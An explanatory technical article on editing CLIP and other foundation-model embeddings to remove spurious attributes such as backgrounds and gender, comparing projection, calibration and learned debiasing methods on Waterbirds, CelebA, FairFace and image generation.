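# Editing Foundation Model Embeddings to Remove Spurious Directions

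## Shared encoders and the directions inside their embeddings

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. One can picture an embedding as an arrow in a space of several hundred dimensions, where similar inputs have arrows that point in similar directions. Developers pretrain an encoder once on a large, general dataset. Other people then build classifiers, search tools and image generators on its embeddings, usually without changing the encoder itself. An encoder reused this way is a shared encoder, and many foundation models are shared encoders or contain one.

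Reusing an encoder saves labels and computing time, but it also spreads the encoder's faults. For example, if the embedding of a skin photograph carries a strong trace of a ruler placed beside the mole, every diagnostic tool built on that embedding can learn to rely on the ruler. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to audit encoders directly, since a flaw in a shared encoder may affect every downstream task instead of just one, as in an ordinary classifier. Editing an embedding means changing the vectors, or the encoder that produces them, after pretraining to remove the unwanted trace while keeping the useful content.

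### CLIP, zero-shot classifiers and linear probes

Much of the research on such edits uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each ends in a linear map into a shared space.

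A training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs (32,768 in the original runs), embeds every image and every text, and rescales each vector to length one, so that the cosine similarity of an image and a text is their dot product. It computes this similarity for every image with every text. The loss raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones, so a photo of a duck ends up close to a caption like "a duck on a lake". The objective doesn't distinguish the duck from the lake, and encoding anything in the picture that helps to identify the right caption lowers the loss.

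To classify images with CLIP, one writes a text prompt for each class, say "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and embeds the prompts. A new image goes to the class whose prompt embedding is closest to its own. This is a zero-shot classifier, so called because it needs no labeled examples of the task. If $z$ is the image embedding and $w_k$ the embedding of the prompt for class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

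$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot w_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z \cdot w_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant from pretraining that sets how sharply the probabilities separate. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on the ImageNet benchmark this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image network that had trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled pictures.

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the frozen encoder's embeddings of labeled images for the task. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP with probes rather than full retraining because a probe is not flexible enough to compensate for defects in the embedding. On most of their datasets, the zero-shot classifier scored 10 to 25 points below a probe fitted to the full training data.

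A zero-shot classifier and a linear probe both compute a score by taking the dot product of the embedding with a vector of weights. The zero-shot classifier gets its weights from the text encoder and can inherit associations from the pretraining captions, while the probe learns its weights from its own training set and can inherit coincidences in that set. Radford and colleagues warned in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that the pretraining data share with the test data. They also found that fitting a probe on ImageNet raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, while its average accuracy on seven sets of differently collected images fell slightly. They could not say with confidence whether the gain came mainly from exploiting spurious correlations.

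### Spurious attributes and the two standard test beds

A spurious attribute correlates with the label in the data but has no bearing on whether the label is right. A Clever Hans feature gives right answers for a wrong reason, so the answers fail when the data change. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner's posture. A ruler beside a mole is a spurious attribute of the photograph whether or not any model uses it. It becomes a Clever Hans feature once predictions depend on it, as CLIP's similarities turned out to depend on printed text.

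The same two image datasets appear in nearly all experiments on this problem, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced both in their present form. One of them, Waterbirds, consists of birds cut out of an existing set of photographs and pasted onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the type of bird, and the spurious attribute is the background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

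CelebA is a collection of real photographs of celebrity faces. The label is hair color (blond or dark), and the spurious attribute is gender. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Each dataset has two labels and two values of the spurious attribute, hence four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group fares worst. A made-up Waterbirds classifier, tested on 100 images from each group, shows why researchers report it:

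| Group | Share of training set | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 72% | 99 |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 75 |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 95 |
| Waterbird on land | 2% | 50 |

Worst-group accuracy is 50%. Average accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their Waterbirds test set so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure, then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Here that gives 0.72 × 99 + 0.04 × 75 + 0.22 × 95 + 0.02 × 50 = 96.2%, which is 46.2 points above the worst group. A plain mean of the four rows would give 79.8%, about 30 points above the worst group. Two papers that report "average accuracy" on Waterbirds may therefore have calculated it differently.

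The gap is also misleading on its own. If an edit left accuracy in the four groups at 60%, 55%, 58% and 50%, the weighted average would drop to 59.2% and the gap to 9.2 points. This would look like a large improvement in fairness, even though no group would be classified more accurately than before. A good edit raises worst-group accuracy without lowering the average much.

Real classifiers show gaps as large as the one in the invented example. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models in the ordinary way and measured their test accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The problem wasn't visible in the training results because accuracy on the training images was nearly perfect in every group.

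CLIP embeddings have this problem too, but its form depends on the classifier on top. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) compares linear probes with zero-shot classifiers on two CLIP image encoders, a smaller ResNet-50 and a larger vision transformer, ViT-L/14. The linear-probe figures come from earlier work by Zhang and Ré. All numbers are percentages.

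| Encoder and classifier | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 77.3 | 39.6 | 82.3 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-50, linear probe | 93.5 | 7.9 | 94.7 | 11.9 |
| ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 84.4 | 45.3 | 87.6 | 72.8 |
| ViT-L/14, linear probe | 97.6 | 65.9 | 94.7 | 28.3 |

The probe has the higher average accuracy in every row. In three of the four comparisons it also has much lower worst-group accuracy, in one case 7.9%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The exception is ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, where the probe's worst-group accuracy is higher. So the embedding alone doesn't determine how much harm a spurious attribute does. The same vectors give a modest gap between average and worst-group accuracy with one set of classifier weights and a very large gap with another.

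For the zero-shot classifiers, Chuang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the prompts. They compared the embeddings of the class prompts with those of prompts that name only a background. One bird prompt was closer to land than to water (cosine similarity 0.75 against 0.66), and the other was closer to water (0.70 against 0.65). The hair-color prompts were similarly closer to one gender or the other.

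### The assumption that an attribute is a direction

Most edits assume that a spurious attribute occupies one direction in the embedding space, or a few. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, the first for how much the bird looks like a waterbird and the second for how watery the scene is. A classifier with weights (1, 0.8) gives a duck in a forest, at (0.5, −0.9), a score of 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22, and a negative score means "landbird". Setting the second number to zero changes the score to 0.5, which correctly means "waterbird". Real embeddings have no labeled axes, and the background direction, if there is one, spans hundreds of coordinates, so an editing method has to estimate it before removing it.

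Stated exactly, the assumption is this. Take any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the attribute. Then the difference of their embeddings is a multiple of one fixed vector $v$, the same for every such pair:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \alpha v.$$

Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. It is a stronger claim than that a linear probe can separate two classes, because a probe can do so even when the individual differences between their embeddings point in many directions.

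Deleting such a direction goes back to word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word in a vocabulary. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News text in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, whose title is an analogy the vectors produced. They took ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*, and computed the difference within each pair. They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on these differences. A single component explained most of the variance, and they used it as the gender direction. Their "neutralize" step subtracted each gender-neutral word vector's projection onto that direction and rescaled the result to length one.

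The neutralize step left out words like *brother* and *queen* because gender is part of their meaning. A vocabulary is a finite list, so a person could pick out the words to exclude. There is no such list for images, so applying one projection to every image embedding also changes those of pictures where the attribute matters.

Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledged that a single gender direction is an approximation. The differences between gendered pairs are not parallel in practice, partly because words have several senses (one can *grandfather* a regulation but not *grandmother* it), and the gender subspace could have more than one dimension. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) measured how much gender information remained after the deletion. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender lean in the original vectors and clustered their edited vectors into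 two groups. The groups matched the original lean with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 gender-leaning words predicted the lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%. *Nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it was still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

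This is strong evidence that removing one direction wasn't enough, but weaker evidence that everything left over was bias. Nurses and caregivers do related work, so their vectors would be close together even in a corpus with no stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues had made a similar point about *mathematician* and *geometry*, which both lean male but belong together for other reasons.

Images raise a further difficulty, because one concept can look completely different from one kind of picture to the next. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested whether a concept keeps the same direction across such changes, using 46 vision encoders and ten families of concepts. They sorted images into kinds (for dirtiness, carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms) and, within each kind, paired clean and dirty examples whose embeddings were close. They then checked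 whether the differences between paired embeddings pointed the same way more often than chance would allow. The differences did so in 99.1% of tests within one kind of picture, but in only 52.2% of tests between kinds.

Results varied widely around that average. The direction from young to old carried over between faces and hands in 94.6% of tests, but the direction from dry to wet did so in only 18.3%. CLIP did much better than encoders trained only on class labels. For clean to dirty, a supervised vision transformer had no detectable shared direction in 11 of 12 comparisons between kinds of scene, while CLIP lacked one in a single comparison. Even CLIP's directions aligned only loosely. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones, its detectable values ran from 0.09 to 0.25 between kinds of scene and from 0.35 to 0.62 within a kind. Some of that looseness must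 be noise, since no two photographs differ in dirtiness alone. Sonthalia and colleagues also didn't test backgrounds, rulers or ink. But the result suggests that a direction estimated on one kind of image may have little effect on another, and CLIP is probably a favorable case.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider literature, most of it on language models. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, is false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. "Gender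 is a direction in CLIP" is too vague to test. They also note that people often confuse whether a linear rule can recover an attribute from an embedding with whether the model's output depends on that attribute. If the output doesn't depend on it, an edit that deletes it won't fix the output.

### Where an edit can act

There are four places to intervene between an input and a prediction, and they protect different people.

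Chuang and colleagues edit the text embeddings, which changes the class prompts' vectors and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. If the prompts have no component along the background direction, the image's component along that direction contributes nothing to the dot product, so the zero-shot classifier stops using it. The edit can also help text-to-image generators that take CLIP's text embedding as input. It doesn't help a linear probe trained on the image embeddings, because the probe doesn't use the text encoder.

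Editing the image embedding protects everyone who uses the edited vectors, whether through prompts, probes or image search, but no one else. Chuang and colleagues mention a method by Wang and colleagues that drops the coordinates of CLIP's embedding most correlated with gender. Everyone who uses the edited vectors also loses any useful information in the deleted part.

Another option is to remove features inside the encoder, before they reach the embedding. Kauffmann and colleagues did this to CLIP so that the downstream classifiers could stay unchanged. Every task that uses the edited encoder benefits, even if its owners don't know about the problem, but those owners also can't opt out of any damage the edit causes.

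The last option is to leave the encoder and its embeddings unchanged and repair the downstream classifier, for example by refitting a linear probe on data with equally sized groups. Chuang and colleagues compare against one such method, Deep Feature Reweighting. On CelebA with the ResNet-50 encoder, one variant raised the probe's worst-group accuracy from 11.9% to 89.6% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, the same variant left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 65.9%. This kind of repair needs labeled data for the task and applies only to that classifier, so other teams that build on the same encoder still start with the original, flawed embeddings.

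## Projecting out a bias direction named by text prompts

Chuang and colleagues proposed an edit that needs only CLIP's text encoder, with no images, labels or training. It relies on CLIP's shared space for text and images. If the caption "a picture of a forest" has an embedding close to those of forest photographs, the caption's embedding can stand in for the forest component of an image embedding.

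### Building the projection

The first step is to write prompts that describe the spurious attribute and leave out the class. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues wrote eight, including "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of an ocean". For CelebA they wrote six, such as "A photo of a man". The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector of $d$ numbers, and the $m$ vectors become the columns of a matrix $A$. The projection matrix is

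$$P_0 = I - A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T.$$

The projection $P_0 = I - A(A^TA)^{-1}A^T$ acts on a class prompt's embedding $w$ from right to left. $A^T$ takes the dot product of $w$ with each spurious prompt's embedding. $(A^TA)^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between these embeddings, so that content they share isn't subtracted twice. Multiplying by $A$ then gives the part of $w$ that is a linear combination of the spurious embeddings, and subtracting this part from $w$ leaves a vector orthogonal to all of them. The zero-shot classifier uses $P_0w_k$ in place of $w_k$ for each class $k$.

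Bolukbasi and colleagues edited word embeddings by removing a direction computed from the differences between paired words, whereas the columns of $A$ are the prompt embeddings themselves. Two columns $a_1$ ("man") and $a_2$ ("woman") span the same plane as $a_1 - a_2$, which is the gender contrast, and $a_1 + a_2$, which is what the two prompts have in common, roughly "photo of a person". $P_0$ therefore deletes this shared content along with the gender contrast.

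A two-number example shows the intended effect. Let the first number stand for the type of bird and the second for the background, with positive values for waterbird and water. The waterbird prompt is (0.6, 0.8) and the landbird prompt is (−0.6, −0.8), so both carry a good deal of background. An image of a waterbird on land is (0.7, −0.7). Its score for "waterbird" is 0.42 − 0.56 = −0.14 and its score for "landbird" is +0.14, so the classifier picks the wrong class. Now take a single spurious prompt, (0, 1), which points exactly along the background axis. Then

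$$P_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

the prompts become (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), and the scores become 0.42 and −0.42. The classifier now picks "waterbird", although the image embedding is the same as before.

Real prompts won't point exactly along the background axis. A picture of a port probably has gulls in it, so a port caption may lean a little toward waterbirds. Suppose the spurious prompt is (0.28, 0.96). The projected waterbird prompt is then about (0.34, −0.10). Its background number is now negative, so water counts as evidence against a waterbird. The classifier still labels the waterbird on land correctly. But an image of a waterbird on water with faint bird features, say (0.2, 0.9), drops from a score of 0.84 to −0.02 after the edit, and the classifier calls it a landbird.

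### Calibrating the matrix with pairs of prompts

To reduce errors of this kind, Chuang and colleagues added pairs of prompts that should mean the same thing once the spurious attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Subtract one embedding in each pair from the other, and put the differences for all $n$ pairs side by side as the columns of a matrix $D$. The calibrated matrix is the $P$ that minimizes

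$$L(P) = \lambda'\,\|PD\|^2 + \|P - P_0\|^2, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda/n,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term penalizes whatever difference remains between the two members of a pair after the edit, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The second keeps $P$ close to the plain projection.

The minimum has a formula. Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives

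$$2(P - P_0) + 2\lambda' PDD^T = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad P^* = P_0\,(I + \lambda' DD^T)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists, because $DD^T$ has no negative eigenvalues.

The singular value decomposition makes it clearer what the new factor, call it $C$, does to a vector. It writes $D$ as $U\Sigma V^T$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions and the singular values in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly the pair differences extend along each. Substituting gives

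$$C = U(I + \lambda'\Sigma^2)^{-1}U^T,$$

so $C$ multiplies a vector's component along a direction with singular value $\sigma$ by $1/(1+\lambda'\sigma^2)$. For CelebA there were two pairs, a dark-haired man and woman and a blond man and woman, and $\lambda$ was 1,000, which makes $\lambda'$ 500. A direction with $\sigma = 0.5$ would keep 0.8% of its component, and one with $\sigma = 0.01$ would keep 95%. Directions in which the pairs don't differ at all stay as they were. $C$ is therefore a graded deletion, strongest where changing the attribute moves the embeddings most, whereas $P_0$ deletes everything in the span of the spurious prompts.

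Chuang and colleagues also prove that $Cw$ solves a second problem, which is to find a vector close to $w$ that is nearly equally similar to both members of each pair. However, the classifier uses $P_0Cw$, and applying $P_0$ after $C$ can undo this near-equality. For example, with the skewed prompt (0.28, 0.96) again, one pair that differs by (0, 0.5), and $\lambda = 1{,}000$, $C$ turns the waterbird prompt into (0.6, 0.003), which has almost no dependence on background. $P_0$ then turns that into (0.55, −0.16), which depends on background again. The two factors work well together if the spurious prompts and the pair differences point in roughly the same directions, but the formulas don't guarantee this.

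### Accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA

Chuang and colleagues obtained the following accuracies, in percent, with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The pairs in the last row name only the spurious attribute, not the class.

| Prompts | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.6 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| Plain projection | 48.1 | 83.6 | 61.4 | 86.4 |
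| Calibrated projection | 74.0 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Calibrated, no class names in pairs | 57.5 | 81.4 | 52.8 | 85.2 |

Plain projection raised worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points on Waterbirds but lowered it by 14.5 points on CelebA. Average accuracy on CelebA rose by 4.1 points, so the edit would have looked successful to someone who checked only the average. Calibration reversed the drop on CelebA and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 34.4 points over the unedited prompts.

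The wording of the prompt pairs matters a lot. When the pairs omitted class names, calibration left worst-group accuracy on CelebA 23.1 points below its starting value. Chuang and colleagues also tried calibration without the initial projection, replacing $P_0$ with the identity matrix. This worked well on CelebA, which they attribute to gender being easy to describe in prompts, but less well on Waterbirds.

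Raising $\lambda$ from 200 to 1,000 increased worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 71.8% to 74.0% and lowered average accuracy from 80.8% to 78.7%. Chuang and colleagues chose 1,000 because worst-group accuracy kept improving, but measuring worst-group accuracy requires group labels. The method needs no labels once $\lambda$ is fixed, and the choice of $\lambda$ has a small effect here.

On the larger encoder, ViT-L/14, calibration raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 68.8% and left average accuracy almost unchanged. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 76.1%, and average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.2%. *SegDebias* (2025), which tests a different edit on the same benchmarks, attributes such small losses in average accuracy to the make-up of the CelebA test set, where the gender shortcut helped the unedited model classify some images correctly.

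The plain-projection result for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds is probably a misprint. The published figures are 61.4% for the worst group, 86.4% on average and a gap of 25.0 points. The same three figures appear for ResNet-50 on CelebA, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The ResNet-50 figures recur in a separate experiment on the components of the method, so the ViT-L/14 figures are the suspect ones. Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, give the same 86.4% average but 45.3% for the worst group, which is exactly the worst-group accuracy of the unedited prompts. Their CelebA figures for plain projection match the original ones, so they may have copied the row with one correction instead of rerunning the experiment. Plain projection may therefore have raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points in this setting, or not at all.

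Other papers report mixed results for plain projection. *BendVLM* (2024) measures how well hair-color prompts rank CelebA images, using the AUC, the probability that a random matching image scores above a random non-matching one. Plain projection raised the lowest AUC of any group from 0.761 to 0.807 on ViT-L/14 and from 0.701 to 0.775 on the smaller ViT-B/16. Calibration did no better on either encoder. These gains are compatible with the harm in the table above, which was measured with a different encoder and metric. AUC depends only on the order of scores within a group, so a group can have a good AUC and still get wrong labels if an edit shifts all its scores past the decision threshold. Such a shift could explain some of the damage to CelebA's worst group.

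The results of projection also depend on the attribute and the prompts. In *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024), plain projection on ResNet-50 left a gap between average and worst-group accuracy of 21.4 points when the spurious attribute was chubbiness, 8.5 points when it was age, and 7.0 when it was wearing a hat. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell after projecting out a single broad background prompt.

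### Editing the text and editing the images

It may seem odd that changing only the prompts can remove the influence of something in the image. The reason is that $P_0$ is symmetric and that applying it twice is the same as applying it once. For an image embedding $x$ and a class prompt $w$,

$$x \cdot (P_0w) = (P_0x)\cdot w = (P_0x)\cdot(P_0w).$$

In the first two-number example, projecting the image instead of the prompts gives (0.7, 0) and the same scores of 0.42 and −0.42.

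CLIP computes its scores from vectors rescaled to length one. Rescaling a projected image vector multiplies all of its class scores by the same factor, which changes the model's confidence but not the winning class. Rescaling the projected prompts can change the winning class, because the factor differs from class to class. The calibrated matrix isn't symmetric, so the matching edit to image vectors uses its transpose, which applies $P_0$ first and $C$ second.

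In the simplest version of their method, Molahasani and colleagues use a language model to suggest the spurious attributes, then apply the plain projection to both images and prompts. By the identity above, if the prompts are rescaled in the same way, projecting the images as well can't change the predicted class.

The choice between editing the text embeddings and editing the image embeddings matters to anyone who trains a linear probe on the image embeddings, since the text edit leaves the probe's inputs unchanged. The ResNet-50 probe with 7.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds would still score 7.9%. Distributing $P_0x$ in place of $x$ would remove the background component along the eight prompts. But a probe trained on labeled images could still use any background information that lies in other directions, much as Gonen and Goldberg's classifiers recovered gender from edited word vectors.

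*FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024) edits both image and text embeddings, learning a separate nonlinear function for each. The training objective rewards statistical dependence between the new embeddings and the class label, penalizes dependence on the spurious attribute, and rewards agreement between matching images and texts. Training alternates between the two functions, solving for each in closed form while the other is fixed, and took 32 seconds on Waterbirds. If there are no labels, the method uses CLIP's zero-shot predictions instead and updates the class predictions after each round.

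Without training labels, FairerCLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.1% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA with ViT-L/14, against 68.8% and 76.1% for calibrated projection. With ResNet-50, it scored slightly higher on Waterbirds (74.8% against 74.0%) and slightly lower on CelebA (80.4% against 82.2%). The comparison isn't quite even, because FairerCLIP trains on images from the task and Dehdashtian and colleagues tuned its settings on validation data labeled for the spurious attribute. It also learns its functions for one set of classes at a time, so the edited embeddings don't suit every use of the encoder.

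### Image search

A search engine built on CLIP embeds a query and returns the images with the most similar embeddings, so editing the query's embedding changes the results. Chuang and colleagues tested this on FairFace, a set of face photographs labeled by gender, race and age, with ten queries like "a photo of a smart person" or "a photo of an evil person". They measured imbalance with MaxSkew@1000. For each group, they took the logarithm of the group's share of the first 1,000 results divided by an equal share, and MaxSkew@1000 is the largest of these values. Zero means every group has an equal share. With two genders, 0.206 means that one gender fills about 61% of the results.

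Dehdashtian and colleagues put plain and calibrated projection side by side. Lower is better.

| Query embedding | Gender, ViT-B/32 | Gender, ViT-L/14 | Race, ViT-B/32 | Race, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.743 | 0.768 |
| Plain projection | 0.146 | 0.349 | 0.755 | 0.605 |
| Calibrated projection | 0.102 | 0.200 | 0.638 | 0.461 |
| FairerCLIP | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.408 | 0.428 |

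On ViT-L/14, plain projection raised gender skew from 0.206 to 0.349, which corresponds to one gender filling about 71% of the results. Calibration returned it to roughly its original level. The same kind of edit lowered gender skew on the smaller encoder and racial skew on the larger one, so failures can't be predicted from the encoder or the attribute alone.

In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of projection also depends on the query. On FairFace with a third encoder, ViT-B/16, projection lowered gender skew from 0.229 to 0.154 for adjectives and from 0.195 to 0.150 for activities, but raised it from 0.337 to 0.374 for occupations. Race skew for occupations also rose, from 0.574 to 0.753.

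A projection can increase the bias it targets if the deleted directions were offsetting an opposite bias in the rest of the embedding. Suppose that for some query the deleted directions favor images of men by 0.30 and the rest of the embedding favors images of women by 0.25. The unedited query leans toward men by only 0.05, but after the deletion it leans toward women by 0.25. It's unclear whether this explains the FairFace numbers, but it can happen whenever gender affects image embeddings outside the span of the prompts.

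### Image generation

Chuang and colleagues also edited the embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" and gave them to a text-to-image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1. They wanted a single matrix that would work for every prompt, so they built the pairs from 80 job titles and kept 20 others for testing. They left out $P_0$ and used only the graded factor $C$ because they wanted to balance gender in the pictures rather than remove it.

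The matrix generalized well to new job titles, reducing the average distance between the embeddings of "male" and "female" versions of the unseen jobs from 0.54 to 0.16. The generated images changed much less. Chuang and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of the most and least common groups, using CLIP itself to classify gender and race. For unseen jobs, this gap fell from 0.412 to 0.354 for gender and from 0.528 to 0.455 for race. The drop was somewhat larger when human annotators labeled 25 images per job, from 0.472 to 0.372 for gender and from 0.723 to 0.589 for race. The results varied widely from job to job, and the model produced no women for carpenters and builders either before or after the edit.

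A 70% reduction in the distance between embeddings reduced gender imbalance by 14% on the automatic measure. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the generator adds biases from its own training data, which an edit to the text embedding can't remove.

### When the user asks for a female doctor

A projection that removes gender from "a photo of a doctor" also removes it from "a photo of a female doctor", even though the user specified it. The calibration loss explicitly penalizes any difference between the male and female versions of a prompt. The fall in distance from 0.54 to 0.16 therefore counts as success when the user hasn't specified a gender, but it means losing requested information when the user has.

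Hirota and colleagues measured how much useful gender information projection destroys. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 prompts that named a gender and an occupation, generated 100 images for each, and had people label the gender shown. The unedited model always produced the requested gender, but with the projected text encoder it did so in 58% of the images for "female" prompts and 79% for "male" ones. On prompts that named no gender, projection only reduced the imbalance score from 0.51 to 0.47, where zero is perfect balance.

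Their alternative, SANER, edits neutral prompts and tries to leave the others unchanged. It adds a small two-layer network after the text encoder and trains it on 170,624 captions that mention people. A program rewrites each caption in a neutral form ("a person is eating salad") and in one form per gender. The main loss makes the edited neutral caption equally similar to the male and female versions. A second loss keeps the edited embedding of the original caption, including any gendered words, close to the unedited one. With SANER, Stable Diffusion produced the requested gender every time, and the imbalance score fell to 0.39. Accuracy on ImageNet went from 65.4% to 65.2%. SANER requires a training run and a list of gendered words, but no image labels. It still edits only the text side, and Hirota and colleagues name the image encoder as an area for future work.

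Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, keep the projection and add a rule for when to apply it. For image captioning, they take 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ mainly in the person's gender and record a captioning model's internal representation of each image. They use a singular value decomposition of the differences between paired representations to find the main gender directions, and project out the top two. They observe that images with a clearly visible gender have a larger component along these directions than ambiguous ones do, so they project only the representations whose component falls below a threshold.

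The rule reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. With the captioning model LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions that used a gendered word for a person of unclear gender fell from 36.2% to 23.0%. For people whose gender was clear, where such a word is appropriate, it fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Projecting every image would have lowered these shares to 20.3% and 61.9%, so the threshold kept gendered words in about seven points more of the captions where they were appropriate and about three points more of those where gender was unclear.

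In image generation with FLUX.1-dev, by contrast, Lin and colleagues found that the projection of Chuang and colleagues kept the requested gender in every image but barely improved gender balance. On prompts with no stated gender, the majority gender made up 93.2% of the images for a typical occupation before the edit and 92.3% after it. For this task, BioPro dropped the threshold and added a term that moves the embeddings of prompts for one gender toward those for the other. This lowered the majority share to 67.8%, with the wrong gender in 0.2% of images whose prompts specified one.

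The two experiments gave different results on whether projection erases a gender requested in the prompt. They used different generators and prompts, and Lin and colleagues labeled the images with a vision-language model, while Hirota and colleagues used people, so how much of the requested gender is lost may be specific to Stable Diffusion. In both experiments, deleting the gender directions from the text embedding did little to balance the images when the prompt didn't mention gender.

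## Choosing the direction: prompts, example images and language-model suggestions

Deleting a vector from an image embedding helps only if the vector matches the way images encode the spurious attribute. A little algebra shows what a mismatch does. Let $x$ be an image embedding, $w_y$ the prompt embedding of its true class, $w_o$ that of the other class, and $a$ a vector of length one. The zero-shot classifier is right when the margin $M = x\cdot w_y - x\cdot w_o$ is positive. Deleting $a$ from $x$ changes the margin to

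$$M' = M - (x\cdot a)\,(a\cdot w_y - a\cdot w_o).$$

Suppose $a$ stands for a land background, and its similarity is 0.75 to the landbird prompt, 0.65 to the waterbird prompt and 0.25 to a photo of a duck in a forest. Removing $a$ from the photo's embedding raises the duck's margin by 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. If the margin was −0.02, it becomes 0.005, and the classifier gets the duck right. For a landbird in a forest with the same similarity to $a$, the removal lowers the margin by 0.025, because the background was helping the classifier. Removing a vector that is equally similar to both class prompts doesn't change any margins, and removing one that is closer to the wrong class prompt lowers the margins it was meant to raise.

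### Background photographs in place of captions

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, compared vectors from captions with vectors from photographs. For each Waterbirds test image, they looked up the background in the dataset's records, deleted one vector matching that background from the image's embedding, and ran the zero-shot classifier. They tested a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet version of CLIP.

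| Deleted vector | ViT, worst group | ViT, average | ResNet, worst group | ResNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.67 | 90.41 | 36.14 | 92.89 |
| Caption naming land or a body of water | 17.45 | 86.31 | 26.64 | 92.07 |
| Caption naming the scene, such as a lake or forest | 46.57 | 89.43 | 44.24 | 93.09 |
| Photo of some land or water scene | 54.83 | 86.95 | 66.82 | 86.41 |
| Photo of the same type of scene | 57.94 | 87.51 | 71.34 | 81.68 |

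The broad caption halved worst-group accuracy on the ViT, and a photo of the same type of scene raised it by 22 points. But the two vectors differ in specificity as well as source. At equal specificity, photos beat captions by 37 points for broad categories and by 11 points for types of scene. A caption that named the scene raised worst-group accuracy instead of lowering it. The photos also reduced average accuracy, most of all on the ResNet, where it fell by 11 points.

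Under the margin formula, the broad caption could have done harm in two ways. Its embedding may be closer to the wrong class in these encoders, or the deletion may overcorrect, so that the water background no longer helps classify waterbirds on water and they become the new worst group.

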